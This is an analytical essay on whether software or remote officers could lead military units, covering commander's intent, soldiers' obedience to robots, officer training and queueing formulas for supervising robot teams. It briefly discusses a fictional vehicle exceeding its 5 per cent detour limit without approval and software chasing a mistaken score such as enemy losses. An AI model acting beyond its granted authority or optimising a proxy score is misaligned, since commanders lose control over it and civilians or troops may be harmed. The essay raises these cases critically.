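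Existing robots react to a short list of events that engineers foresaw. For example, the lead vehicle at Fort Knox stopped when it detected a possible target. David Roberts, who heads the British arm of the robot maker ARX Robotics, says his company's machines can follow waypoints, detect people, avoid collisions and stop for safety, according to JawaPos. He expects "mission-level" autonomy, in which a commander sets a vehicle's goal without controlling each movement, to develop within one to two years, though he has a reason to be optimistic because he sells such robots. Even if he is right, a vehicle could reach its goal by itself and still be unable to tell that the goal was no longer worth reaching.

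Simulated battles would be an inexpensive way to test whether a machine can make these decisions. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) describes an Army Research Laboratory study in which 13 soldiers spent two weeks operating a simulated formation. It had a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and shared drones, and fought a human-controlled opposing force. The formation adapted quickly and developed effective ways to coordinate. But people led it, so the study provides little evidence about whether software could have led it.

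The same set-up could test a machine leader, with software issuing the orders in some battles and lieutenants in others. Both should get the same late and partly wrong reports. The opponent should stay human, because a person will notice if the software always sends one vehicle up the hill first, and will put a mine there. Partway through, an event should make the original plan useless. The researchers should score each side on whether it achieved the captain's purpose. If they scored enemy losses instead, software trained on that score might chase a retreating enemy and leave the crossroads empty. Even if the software did well, the result would need to be checked outdoors.

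### Changing the plan within the commander's intent

After a plan fails, software has to account for what went wrong, what forces remain, what the commander wanted and which limits still apply. It should then produce a new plan or detect that it needs a new order. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional ground vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to surgery after air threats rule out a helicopter.

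The vehicle offers its commander three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, the slowest is steep and well hidden, and the middle one runs partly under trees. The commander picks the middle route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. On the way it raises dust, so it slows down on its own authority, which adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey time. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The only suitable detour adds 7 per cent, and the message reporting this does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it partway through, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

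Hepworth and colleagues see the detour as mission command working as it would between people. The story shows what they mean by following intent, but they invented both the vehicle and the successful outcome, so it is no evidence that a machine can do this. The order also uses the word "notify" without specifying whether the vehicle must wait for an answer. A human driver would probably go without one if carrying a dying soldier, but might reasonably wait if carrying a prisoner. The software has to treat the time limit as flexible and the need for concealment as fixed, and it has to get that distinction from something other than the wording of the order. A general rule that relaxes limits when the radio fails would be dangerous, because an enemy could trigger it by jamming the signal.

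Their paper also has a table of mission-command principles, with verdicts on whether a machine can meet them. They take the verdicts from Bunker's 2020 paper, which predates today's language models. The verdicts cover the seven principles that the US Army lists.

| Principle | Can a machine meet it? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Engineers can train, test and certify a system for a particular mission |
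| Risk acceptance | Yes | Software can put numbers on risks and choose a course of action |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Researchers disagree on whether it can extend from technical matters to ethical ones |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Intent can set bounds on what a machine does, but uncertainty in battle makes the bounds hard to apply |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Simple tasks translate well, while broad missions contain unstated actions |
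| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Complicated situations make it more likely that a machine will misread the task or exceed its authority |
| Mutual trust | No | A commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine cannot return it |

The two clear yes answers are less certain than they look. Competence varies from task to task, as Nichols's uneven agents showed. On risk, software can estimate the chance that the enemy will spot a vehicle on each route. In the story, though, the vehicle only calculated the risks, while the commander accepted them and decided how much to delay the wounded soldier to protect everyone else.

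The "no" for mutual trust may matter least when all the subordinates are robots. Hepworth and colleagues think a commander and a machine can work together if the commander has well-founded confidence in it. A machine that leads soldiers would need more than confidence from them. The four "yes and no" answers cover most of the work of interpretation. They depend on the order and on what happens next, so it helps to follow one order as it is carried out.

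### Holding a bridge when civilians arrive

A captain orders a platoon of robots to hold a bridge until six in the morning. At half past four, about 60 people on foot start to cross from the enemy's side, some of them pushing carts. The cameras show no weapons.

The software might be able to work out what to do from the purpose of the order, but not from the word "hold" alone. If the captain wants the bridge so that the battalion can cross at six, the platoon can let the civilians cross as long as the roadway is clear by then. If the purpose is to stop enemy tanks, and engineers have fixed explosives to the bridge, the platoon has to get people off quickly and keep others from getting on, because nobody can blow it up with civilians on it. And if the captain is keeping an escape route open for a nearby town, the platoon is there to let these people cross.

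To test whether software follows intent, testers can keep the order, the map and the camera pictures the same and change only the sentence that states the purpose. Software that responds identically in all three cases is following the task and ignoring the intent. A current language model would probably pass a written version of this test, because the description would state that civilians are present and the purpose would make the answer fairly clear.

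The decision is harder in the field. Suppose the battalion crosses at six, and two soldiers with the platoon can search people, each taking a minute per person. If they start at 4:30, they will finish 60 people by five, but 300 people would take them until seven, an hour too late. Software can calculate this at once and warn the captain while there is still time to send more searchers, hold people on the far bank or find another crossing. It might well do so sooner than a tired lieutenant. A platoon made up only of robots would have nobody to look under a coat, so it would have to keep people waiting or let them through unsearched while watching them.

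At ten past five, mortar shells land behind the crowd and people start to run towards the bridge. A detector may classify dozens of people running at a defended position as an assault. Under the arrangement at Fort Knox, the vehicles would send an operator cropped images of what they had detected. A cropped image of a running man may leave out the explosions he is running from. The operator would need a wider image and enough time to look at it.

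A competent lieutenant would hold fire, stop the searches, wave people through, turn the guns towards the far bank in case enemy soldiers followed, and tell the captain that the battalion might be late. Software could do most of this if somebody had written a rule for a crowd under shellfire. The commander Petraeus and Flanagan describe would set such limits in advance. But the next crowd may include a man who refuses to leave a broken cart in the middle of the bridge, or a few soldiers trying to surrender, and no commander can write a rule for everything that could happen in ninety minutes. None of the trials has tested software on a case that its designers left out.

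A platoon leader may also have to set aside the captain's purpose, for example if the only way to clear the bridge by six is to drive civilians back into the shelling. The statement of intent covers the battalion and the time but not this case. The lieutenant would try to reach the captain and, if the radio was dead, would let the battalion be late, reasonably assuming that the captain would have wanted that. For a machine leader to do the same, its designers would have to rank the civilians' safety above the timetable before the platoon set out, and show that the software keeps to that ranking when its sensors detect a crowd running at its guns.

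## Whether soldiers would follow a machine or a remote leader

If mortar shells land near a bridge where two soldiers are searching civilians, software might correctly order them to stop searching, stay at the bridge and wave people across. The soldiers might run for cover instead. A lieutenant can make it easier for them to stay by standing there too. Whether they would stay for a machine or a remote leader speaking through a headset depends on what they get from a leader besides instructions.

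### What leaders do besides decide

A sergeant who says that a gap in the wire is safe enough to run through, and then goes first, shows the squad that he believes it. Software cannot back its estimate this way, because only other people get hurt if it is wrong. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that designers can program an AI supervisor to seek certain outcomes, which in a sense gives both it and the human worker a stake in the result. But even if software shared a squad's goal of taking a hill, only the soldiers would risk dying in the attempt.

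A squad leader may also notice that a machine-gunner who usually jokes has gone quiet, or that someone has stopped eating. Sensors might measure a soldier's pulse and hours of sleep more accurately than a sergeant could guess them, but the sergeant knows what that soldier's silence means and can stand watch in his place or put him next to a friend.

Discipline requires soldiers to accept their leader's authority to punish them. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reports Jois and Wagner's finding that people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot, and might not accept its authority to punish at all. An army could have software report offences, such as falling asleep on guard, to a human officer. But that officer would have to judge the offence from a distance, perhaps without knowing that the soldier had already been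 awake for two nights. A report would also come too late to stop a soldier who is aiming a rifle at a prisoner.

### How strong the evidence on cohesion is

Armies have long believed that soldiers fight for people they know. Ardant du Picq, a French colonel who died in 1870, saw new rifles and artillery make battle so frightening that coercion and discipline no longer kept men from running. He thought morale came from command, discipline, comradeship and organization together, according to an essay in Ares & Athena (2024), a journal of the British Army's Centre for Historical Analysis and Conflict Research. He wrote that four brave strangers would not dare attack a lion, but four less brave men who knew and relied on each other would. The sociologist Anthony King argues that cohesion in a modern army exists mainly within the platoon, because everyone in it knows everyone else.

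Du Picq and King draw on observation and history, which cannot easily separate cause from effect. Close-knit platoons may fight better, but winning and surviving may also make platoons close-knit. An army cannot test this by randomly giving half its platoons a leader who shares the danger and then sending all of them into battle. The most famous figure in this field comes from the American writer S.L.A. Marshall, who claimed that fear kept 85 per cent of soldiers in small units from firing their weapons in the Second World War. It is also among the least reliable, and historians have long disputed how he arrived at it.

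Armies can also put too much faith in morale. Before 1914, the French army used du Picq's ideas to build a doctrine of all-out attack, which contributed to disastrous battles in the first month of the war.

For machine leaders, the biggest gap in this evidence is that it does not show how much of a squad's cohesion comes from its leader and how much from the other soldiers. Du Picq's example of four men does not include a sergeant. If the bond is mostly between equals, a squad that took orders from software would keep most of it. But if a sergeant creates the bond by training the squad and settling its quarrels for a year before combat, a squad without one might not notice the loss until its first hard fight.

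### Experiments with machines in charge

The most encouraging result for machine leaders comes from a Lego assembly experiment. In *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) had 24 people each fetch and build eight kits of parts with a human assistant and a robot "co-leader". In one round the participant assigned all the work, in another the participant chose only his or her own tasks, and in a third the robot assigned everything. Planning and assembly together took about 15 minutes on average when the participant assigned all the work and about nine when the robot did.

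Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, although the researchers had expected people to want at least some control. One participant said that planning for three workers had been a headache, but another found "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers".

Gombolay and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a human co-leader, who pretended to work out the schedule with pen and paper while the same software produced it. Participants rated this person higher on trust, respect and appreciation than earlier participants had rated the robot. People were happy to let a machine divide up the work, but they felt less valued by it than by a person. A platoon could use such software to draw up the guard roster or share out ammunition, but the Lego task does not show whether soldiers would let it choose who goes first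 through barbed wire.

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Placing robots in positions of authority*, tested whether people who wanted to quit a task would continue when a human or a robot urged them to. They modelled the experiment on Stanley Milgram's, in which an authority figure pressed people to give what they believed were electric shocks, but used a boring task instead. Participants renamed computer files for up to 80 minutes, and were told three times beforehand that they could leave whenever they liked. If they tried to quit, the experimenter urged them to go on, with growing insistence. The experimenter was a man in a lab coat for half of the participants and a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice, for the other half.

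In the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), two of the researchers report that 86 per cent of participants kept renaming files to the end for the man, and 46 per cent did so for the robot. People argued with the robot and offered it compromises. Some carried on even though they thought it might be broken. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues again found that about half of participants kept going for a robot in later experiments, described in *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (2016). Neither the robot's body nor whether it seemed to act by itself made a detectable difference. The researchers suspect that its apparent authority matters more.

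An army needs soldiers who will obey an order to run through a gap in the wire when they would rather not, but who will refuse an order to shoot a prisoner. Someone who keeps obeying a robot that seems broken may not be good at telling these orders apart, so an army should not simply want the 46 per cent to be higher.

Military training does not seem to make people more obedient to robots. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) describes two experiments in which 60 civilians and 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy practised finding enemy vehicles in blurry radar images. Each time they asked to move on to the test, a coach told them to keep practising, up to four times. The researchers measured how long they continued after first asking to stop.

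| Coach | Civilians, average minutes | Cadets, average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 | 27.6 |
| Nao, a small humanoid robot | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| Modified Roomba, a disc-shaped robot on wheels | 9.8 | 11.4 |
| Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall | Not tested | 7.8 |

Both groups found the vehicles about as accurately under the robots as under the human, so they had not stopped trying. Rank may explain part of the gap for cadets, because their human coach was a fourth-year cadet and most of them were in their first year, while the robots had no rank. An army could give a robot a rank, as Major Bell imagined with his armoured corporal, but that may not be enough. According to *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025), earlier experiments found that people may not see a robot as the leader even when researchers introduce it as one, and that they follow robots' advice mainly when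 little seems to depend on it.

A machine may have more influence if it speaks for a person. At the University of Toronto, 32 people got help from a humanoid robot called Pepper, which acted either as the experimenter or as a human experimenter's assistant. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that participants were more likely to trust the robot when it was the assistant. This is a reason to prefer software that helps a sergeant to software that replaces one.

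*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that 236 West Point cadets were better than comparable civilians at judging when to trust an algorithm's advice in identifying a target. The study tested advice rather than orders, so cadets who use an algorithm's advice sensibly might still resent taking orders from it.

### What changes when people can die

Participants in these experiments risked at most a wasted hour, and they could walk out without facing a court martial or abandoning a friend. They had never met their robot before and would never need it again, whereas a squad lives with its leader for months. A university also ran each experiment, and participants probably trusted it not to harm them.

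Mortal danger could shift the results in either direction. Soldiers might refuse a program's order to cross open ground, or they might follow the program gratefully if it had warned them of three ambushes in a row. They might then forgive its first serious mistake less readily than a sergeant's, partly because a sergeant shares the consequences with the squad. The research on robot coaches cites earlier findings that people tolerate flawed machines less than flawed people.

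Gombolay and colleagues' pretence would be worth repeating in a two-week field exercise with cold, sleep-deprived soldiers. Software could write the orders for every squad. Half the squads would hear them from their own sergeant, and half directly from the software. Observers could then compare how quickly the squads moved, which orders they questioned, and whether they still obeyed after a bad one. Since the orders would be equally good, any difference would come from who gave them. Observers would still learn little about the effects of fear of death, but they would learn much more about soldiers than they could from a file-renaming task.

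### A chatbot version of a colonel

An American officer, Major Mike Eads, has built a partial substitute for his commander, Colonel Donald Neal of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment in Germany. *My Commander Is Available 24/7* (Eads, 2025) describes D6.1, a version of ChatGPT that imitates Neal. Eads, who was the regiment's executive officer, had ChatGPT interview him about Neal for about eight hours over several sessions. He then added Neal's written guidance to his staff and the results of a personality test. He tested the chatbot on real staff work and corrected it.

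During a command post exercise, in which headquarters staff practise without moving troops, the chatbot D6.1 drafted a mission statement, planning guidance and criteria for comparing plans, so the staff could keep planning when Neal was busy. It produced the criteria in under 30 seconds. Eads says preparation time for briefings fell by half and planning time by nearly half. But the staff had also stopped making PowerPoint slides and begun working on different parts of the plan at the same time, so it is unclear how much the chatbot contributed.

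D6.1 could stand in for a commander where he is predictable, such as in the questions he always asks and the kind of plan he tends to prefer. Eads does not report how often its guidance matched what Neal would have said. A simple check would be to put 50 new questions to both and compare the answers. They would probably differ most where the real commander is most needed, because Neal can change his mind after visiting a tired squadron, while the chatbot has only the information people give it. Eads warns that staff may rely on it without checking its work.

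A similar chatbot could help a lieutenant who had lost contact with the captain and wanted to know what the captain would do, but its answer would be an informed guess, not an order. The exercise also doesn't show that soldiers would follow D6.1, because its users were staff officers who wanted a draft approved and knew the real colonel would look at the plans afterwards.

### When the leader is somewhere else

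A remote leader is a person, so soldiers can know them, respect them and argue with them. The leader can be sorry for a mistake and can visit the platoon when it leaves the front line. But the leader does not share the soldiers' danger during the fight, and an order to cross a field sounds different from someone who does not have to cross it. The leader also cannot see a soldier's hands shaking off camera or pull anyone back into a ditch.

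The experiment with the 60 civilians gives a rough idea of what distance alone might do. Half had their coach in the room and half saw it on live video. Participants continued for an average of 15.6 minutes with the coach in the room and 11.7 minutes with it on video, about a quarter less. The difference was borderline statistically significant, and most of the coaches were robots. The experiment also did not test the effect of a leader being safer than the followers, because the coach in the next room was as safe as the participant. A lieutenant in a bunker is much safer than the platoon, and soldiers may mind that more than seeing the lieutenant on video.

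In return, the platoon gets a leader who is less likely to die during an attack, and who can study several drone feeds at once and talk to the leaders of neighbouring platoons without having to take cover. The leader is still at risk, because enemies hunt for command posts too, and the Ares & Athena essays warn that a large or stationary one will not last long.

Rest is another advantage, because a lieutenant who has slept will probably make fewer mistakes than one who has been awake for two days. But if three officers lead the platoon in eight-hour shifts, the soldiers may know none of them well. More alert decisions may be worth that loss of familiarity in a long defence, where exhaustion builds up over weeks. In an attack that lasts two hours, one rested lieutenant could go with the platoon.

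Whether soldiers would follow a remote leader depends largely on which leader leaves the front. If only the lieutenant moves back, the platoon sergeant and four squad leaders still share the danger, and soldiers still take most of their orders from someone beside them. Captains already direct platoons they cannot see. If the squad leaders also move back, nobody with the squad has authority over all of it, and a team leader will probably do the squad leader's job without the rank.

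Units may also become harder to hold together even if every leader stays. Ares & Athena describes a proposal by the retired American general Robert Scales for groups of about 13 soldiers who would hide far forward and direct long-range fire. They would be isolated and might barely be able to move, so they could not work off the adrenaline from fear. Because such a group would rely on a distant headquarters for information and firepower, it would benefit most from a remote commander's wider view, but it would also have the greatest need for someone calm who is physically with them.

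### Where senior commanders would come from

Armies promote their generals from within, from people who once led platoons, and choose platoon sergeants from those who have led squads. Putting machines in the junior posts would leave fewer experienced leaders to promote, which worried Payne.

The supply of candidates for captain could shrink quickly. Suppose a company has three platoons, officers spend equally long as lieutenants and as captains, and the army draws its captains only from platoon leaders. Three lieutenants compete for each captain's post. If software takes over two of the platoons, the army has only one candidate per post and has to promote that person. If software takes over all three, new captains will never have led a platoon. Real armies also have lieutenants in other jobs, which would soften the effect, but few of those jobs involve leading 38 people under fire.

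The damage would take decades to reach the army's highest ranks. Ares & Athena noted in 2024 that the person who will head the British Army in 2050 had probably already become an officer. An army that abolished its platoon leaders in 2030 might get its first chief who had never led a platoon in about 2056, and would then need many years to develop one who had.

Senior commanders need early experience partly so that they know what to ask. Ares & Athena quotes an American general who said that a division commander from the tank force can question a gunner or a pilot closely. But when specialists in secret technical operations bring a paper, he said, his fellow generals do not know what to ask and sign it quickly. A general who had never led soldiers might sign a plan that sends the same exhausted squads to attack for a third night.

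Simulation could replace some of the lost practice. A lieutenant can fight the same simulated attack ten times in a day, and no one is hurt when it fails. The US Army already uses simulations, along with history and theory, in a year-long course for officers who will plan the operations of divisions and corps. But those officers are several years into their careers, so the course builds on their experience in real units and does not show that simulation can replace it.

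An army with few human platoons left could also use simulated subordinates to help choose who leads them. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had people lead AI agents in solving problems. They also repeatedly put the same leaders in charge of randomly chosen groups of people to measure how much difference each leader made. Leaders who did well with the agents strongly tended to do well with people. In both settings, the better leaders asked more questions and shared the talking more evenly. However, the experiment measured existing skill and did not show that leading agents improves it.

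Another reply, in keeping with Rowland and Hester's plan, is to make a robot unit an officer's first command. A lieutenant with a robot platoon would learn to read ground, time an attack and judge what the machines can do, which future generals will need to know. Mistakes would mostly result in lost equipment. But the lieutenant would not learn to lead soldiers who lose heart, resent an unfair order or need to be told that a friend has died. The AI agents that Weidmann and colleagues used at least replied, whereas a robot vehicle gives its lieutenant no practice in listening.

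No army has yet had time to find out whether officers who start with robots become good generals. It would be safer to give each lieutenant a robot platoon first and a human one afterwards. This would take longer, and Ares & Athena estimates that learning a speciality already fills most of an officer's first two decades. The army would also have to keep enough human platoons for every lieutenant, including some it could otherwise replace with machines.

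## How to calculate the number of teams one person can supervise

A lieutenant whose first command was a robot platoon would have to divide attention among several unmanned teams. Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots or teams that one person can direct at an acceptable level of performance. They calculate it with a simple formula, which assumes that teams need help one at a time, but in battle several will often need it at once.

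### The simple formula

The formula depends on only two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a team performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the commander takes to get it performing acceptably again, including working out what is wrong, deciding what to do and giving the order.

Suppose a team of scout vehicles can search for nine minutes before it finishes its area or meets something it cannot handle, and the commander needs one minute to send it on. During those nine minutes, the commander can spend a minute on each of nine other teams. Adding the original team makes ten:

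FO = NT/IT + 1 = 9/1 + 1 = 10

Olsen and Goodrich reached the same result differently in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. A team that needs one minute in every ten takes up a tenth of a person's attention, so ten such teams take up all of it. They used the term "interaction effort" instead of "interaction time" because most of the effort is thinking, and an observer cannot see when thinking starts. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) derived the version above in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* and described it as an upper bound.

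The counts in both papers are of robots, so the formula works for teams only if each team handles its own internal coordination and the commander can deal with it as a single unit. The formula also assumes that the teams are identical and independent. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if one cannot do another's job and the performance of one does not depend on the performance of another. A platoon attack does not meet that condition when one team fires to cover another, because the assault has to stop if the covering team stops firing.

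When robots differ, Crandall and colleagues check whether each one's neglect time is long enough for the person to attend to all the others. A scout team with a neglect time of three minutes would fail this test if the commander also had five supply teams that needed a minute each, because attending to them would take five minutes. It would fail even if the supply teams could wait for 20 minutes. The test is stricter than it needs to be, because a sensible commander would return to the scouts between supply teams.

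Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, so a long neglect time is not always good. If the scout vehicles drove at half speed, they could go 18 minutes without new orders, and the formula would allow 19 teams instead of ten. Those 19 teams would search no more ground than the original ten. Trust also affects how many teams a commander can supervise, because a commander who doubts a robot will step in before it needs help.

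### Adding the time teams spend waiting

With ten teams, the simple formula keeps the commander busy every minute and has each team call just as the previous one finishes. If two call together, one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time, WT, to the formula:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Waiting time has two parts. A team may wait in a queue while the commander helps another team, or because the commander has not noticed that it needs help. A team also waits while the commander remembers what it was doing and thinks about its problem, but Cummings and Mitchell count that delay as interaction time.

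An experiment measured these delays with 12 people, most of them in the military or in officer training, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Three people used each of four levels of automation. At the lowest level, the software displayed the schedule as a table, and at the highest, it armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the person vetoed this within 30 seconds.

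An interaction took 82 seconds on average. Drones that queued waited an average of 35 seconds, but when the person failed to notice a problem, the delay averaged 264 seconds. In the busier sessions, unnoticed problems accounted for 72 per cent of the total delay, which includes the time spent on interactions. Some people forgot to fire and left a drone circling, while others let one fly into a threat area.

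Adding the waiting time cut the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent. The cut was smallest at the highest level of automation, so software that did more of the work reduced the problem but did not remove it. The percentages are rough because there were only three people at each level. Noticing took longer than queueing, so designers might save more time with a clear alarm than with a faster way to give orders.

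### Working out the wait for ten teams

The second formula does not give the length of the wait. The wait depends on the number of teams, which the formula is supposed to calculate.

Factories have the same problem when one mechanic looks after several machines. *Finite-Source Queueing Systems and their Applications* (Sztrik, 2001) describes the standard model, in which the machines break down independently after random times and the mechanic repairs one at a time. Here the teams are the machines and the commander is the mechanic. The limited number of teams matters because a team that is already waiting cannot call again, so the length of the queue affects how fast new requests arrive (O'Reilly, *12.6 Finite Population Model (M / M / 1 with Finite Source)*).

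Suppose nine minutes and one minute are averages, and the actual times vary randomly around them (technically, both follow exponential distributions). The wait can then be built up one team at a time:

1. A single team never queues. It spends one minute in every ten with the commander, so on average there is 0.1 of a team there.
2. A second team that calls will therefore find an average of 0.1 teams ahead of it and wait 0.1 minutes. Each team's full cycle is now 9 + 1 + 0.1 = 10.1 minutes, of which it spends 1.1 waiting or with the commander.
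3. Two teams together put an average of 2 × 1.1/10.1 = 0.22 teams in the queue or with the commander. A third team will find 0.22 teams ahead of it and wait 0.22 minutes.

Repeating the last step up to ten teams gives an average wait of 2.02 minutes. The table shows the wait for different numbers of teams and the capacity the second formula gives for each wait. The last two columns repeat the calculation for contact with the enemy, when each team can go only three minutes without help.

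| Teams | Wait in minutes, NT = 9 | Capacity from that wait | Wait in minutes, NT = 3 | Capacity from that wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 9.2 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 1.4 |

A wait of two minutes gives 9/(1 + 2) + 1, or four teams. But four teams would wait only 0.4 minutes, so four is not the commander's capacity. The wait used in the formula has to match the number of teams being tested. With the wait for six teams, the formula gives 6.2, so the commander can supervise six. With the wait for seven, it gives 5.6, so seven are too many. The capacity is therefore about six, compared with ten from the simple formula.

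In contact, the simple formula gives four teams (3/1 + 1). With ten teams, each would wait six minutes for every three it worked. Three teams narrowly fail the consistency test, with a result of 2.9, so the capacity is about three, though a cautious commander would supervise two.

These figures assume that the commander notices every request immediately. If noticing took one minute on average, capacity would fall from six teams to between four and five, and from about three to about two when in contact.

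The second formula is too cautious in one respect, because it counts a team's wait as the commander's time even though the commander is helping another team meanwhile. With a neglect time of nine minutes, about 7.5 of ten teams are working at any moment, compared with five of six. Ten teams would therefore get more done than six if waiting only delayed them, as it might with supply vehicles parked in a wood. But a team waiting under fire could lose its vehicles. Extra teams also add little work in contact, because about 2.8 of six would be working at any moment, compared with 3.0 of ten.

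Another check is how much of the time the commander would be busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Before contact, six teams would keep this commander busy 56 per cent of the time, and ten teams 83 per cent. In contact, three teams would keep the commander busy 65 per cent of the time, and four teams 79 per cent. A 70 per cent limit therefore allows seven teams before contact and three during it, close to the results from the second formula.

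### Whether the formulas predict what people can do

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) compared the formulas with actual performance. Twelve people, mostly students, used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robots still inside. The number of objects collected levelled off at six robots, but robot losses rose as the team grew from four to six, so Crandall and Cummings put the actual fan-out at four to six robots.

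The simple formula gave a different answer depending on which session the measurements came from. People with only two robots had little else to do and kept changing the robots' routes, which made the neglect times short. Only the sessions with six and eight robots produced predictions in the right range. The formula with waiting time gave similar answers from every session, but they were too low. Neither formula was reliable, nor were the two other methods that Crandall and Cummings tried.

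So an army could not time a lieutenant supervising two teams and calculate from that how many more to add. It would have to test the lieutenant with about as many teams as it planned to assign. The figures of six and three teams in the worked example illustrate how waiting and enemy contact reduce capacity, but they are not staffing figures for a real unit.

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar range from an experiment under easier conditions, without enemy fire. Six experienced pilots supervised up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. They could manage five to ten while keeping track of what was happening, but with more they mostly reacted to problems.

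### When an ambush stops several teams

The queueing model assumes that each team needs help independently of the others. This is reasonable for scout teams that get stuck on different fallen trees, but not for teams driving into the same ambush.

If six teams need help independently of one another and each has a neglect time of nine minutes, all six will need the commander at once for only about two seconds an hour. An ambush could make them all need help immediately. The commander would help the first team right away, while the others waited one, two, three, four and five minutes. The average wait would be 2.5 minutes, compared with 0.7 minutes when requests are independent. If the situation were more confusing and each team needed two minutes of help instead of one, the last team would wait ten minutes.

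An hourly total of requests would hide moments when several teams need help at once. A platoon might make few requests for 50 minutes and then six in ten seconds, and its average neglect time would still look long enough. An army should also limit how long the last team may wait if every team in the same area needs help at the same time. If each team needs one minute of help and the limit is two minutes, the commander could supervise only three teams in that area.

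Cummings and Mitchell observed a much milder version of this problem. One level of automation warned users of upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Some users focused so much on improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Several large queues formed late in the busier sessions, when a number of drones needed difficult new plans. An ambushed commander could make the same mistake by perfecting one team's escape while the other teams waited.

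The order in which a commander helps teams also matters. The commander should probably first help a team that is blocking the others' retreat, even if that team called last. The average wait does not reflect this, because it weights each minute of waiting equally, whether the team is blocking a retreat or sheltered behind a wall.

### Giving one order to many robots

Better autonomy mainly lengthens neglect time. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviewed nine simulator studies, one of them on air traffic control. People managed one or two drones when they had to do much of the navigation or mission management themselves, four or five when software helped with navigation and proposed actions for approval, and eight to twelve when software could carry out more of the work without waiting for approval. In one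 study, people grew so used to accepting the software's usually correct proposals that they attacked more things that were not targets.

Group orders instead shorten the interaction time per robot, because one order covers many robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) explains the benefit using command complexity, which measures how a person's effort grows with the number of robots. If every robot needs its own order, 20 robots take ten times as much effort as two. Effort grows even faster if the person also has to coordinate the robots by hand. For example, someone steering two vehicles that are pushing a box by its corners has to keep switching between them to keep the box straight. But one order to a group might take no longer for 20 robots than for two, provided software divides the work.

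One way to do this is to store tactics that a commander can call by name, as a sports team calls plays from a playbook. Taranta and colleagues built such a system, RISE, at the defence company Northrop Grumman for a DARPA programme on robot swarms in cities. The operator gives orders by sketching and gesturing on a map. For an "overhead scan", the software divides an area into regions and sends drones to cover them. Each drone's own software finds its position, plans a path and avoids obstacles. A "breach" can combine stored tactics for watching a building, entering it, exploring it and securing it.

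In November 2021, one person used RISE to control 84 aircraft and 90 ground vehicles at a military range, while other people kept the robots running. This shows that one person's orders can reach 174 robots. Fan-out is meant to measure how many robots that person could help in time if the robots' plans failed, and the exercise does not establish that number.

Most of the gain from grouping teams comes from software solving problems inside each group, and only part of it from shorter orders. Suppose the commander puts the teams into groups of five, and each group has a neglect time of nine minutes, meaning it can go that long before needing a one-minute order. The commander could then supervise six groups, or 30 teams, but only if the software in each group handles the problems of its individual teams. If the whole group needs the commander whenever any one of its teams has a problem, its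 neglect time falls to 9/5, or 1.8 minutes, and the commander could supervise only two groups, or ten teams.

### Officers in command of swarms

*A Tactical Command Approach to Human Control of Vehicle Swarms* (Beal, 2012) combines group orders with a military hierarchy. Human officers can divide a swarm into units, give another officer command of a unit, and tell units how to move or arrange themselves. If two orders conflict, vehicles follow the one given to the more specific unit.

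Beal's architecture has six levels, with the vehicles at the bottom. The second level treats the swarm as a continuous area, rather like a fluid, and turns an order into a direction and speed at every point in it. The third level keeps vehicles from colliding, and the fourth takes them out of the mission when they need fuel or repair. Both levels can override an officer's order. Officers give their orders at the fifth level, and the sixth is the organization of the officers.

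Orders apply to an area instead of a list of vehicles, so they still work when some vehicles leave to refuel. An officer could order a unit to "spread out and advance 200 meters" without choosing each vehicle's path. Beal did not expect vehicles to be able to follow an order like "take that hill" any time soon. Even some geometric orders fail because of the terrain. For example, boats cannot form a triangle in a harbour if islands are in the way, so Beal preferred orders about position, density and staying connected.

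The design assumes that nearby vehicles can communicate fairly reliably, know roughly where their neighbours are, and can move in approximately any direction the software chooses. It does not cover opening doors or manoeuvring in tight spaces, so it excludes much of what a squad does in a building. Beal's examples simulate the movements of a swarm of 100 vehicles, so they show that the geometry works but not that officers could command the swarm in a fight.

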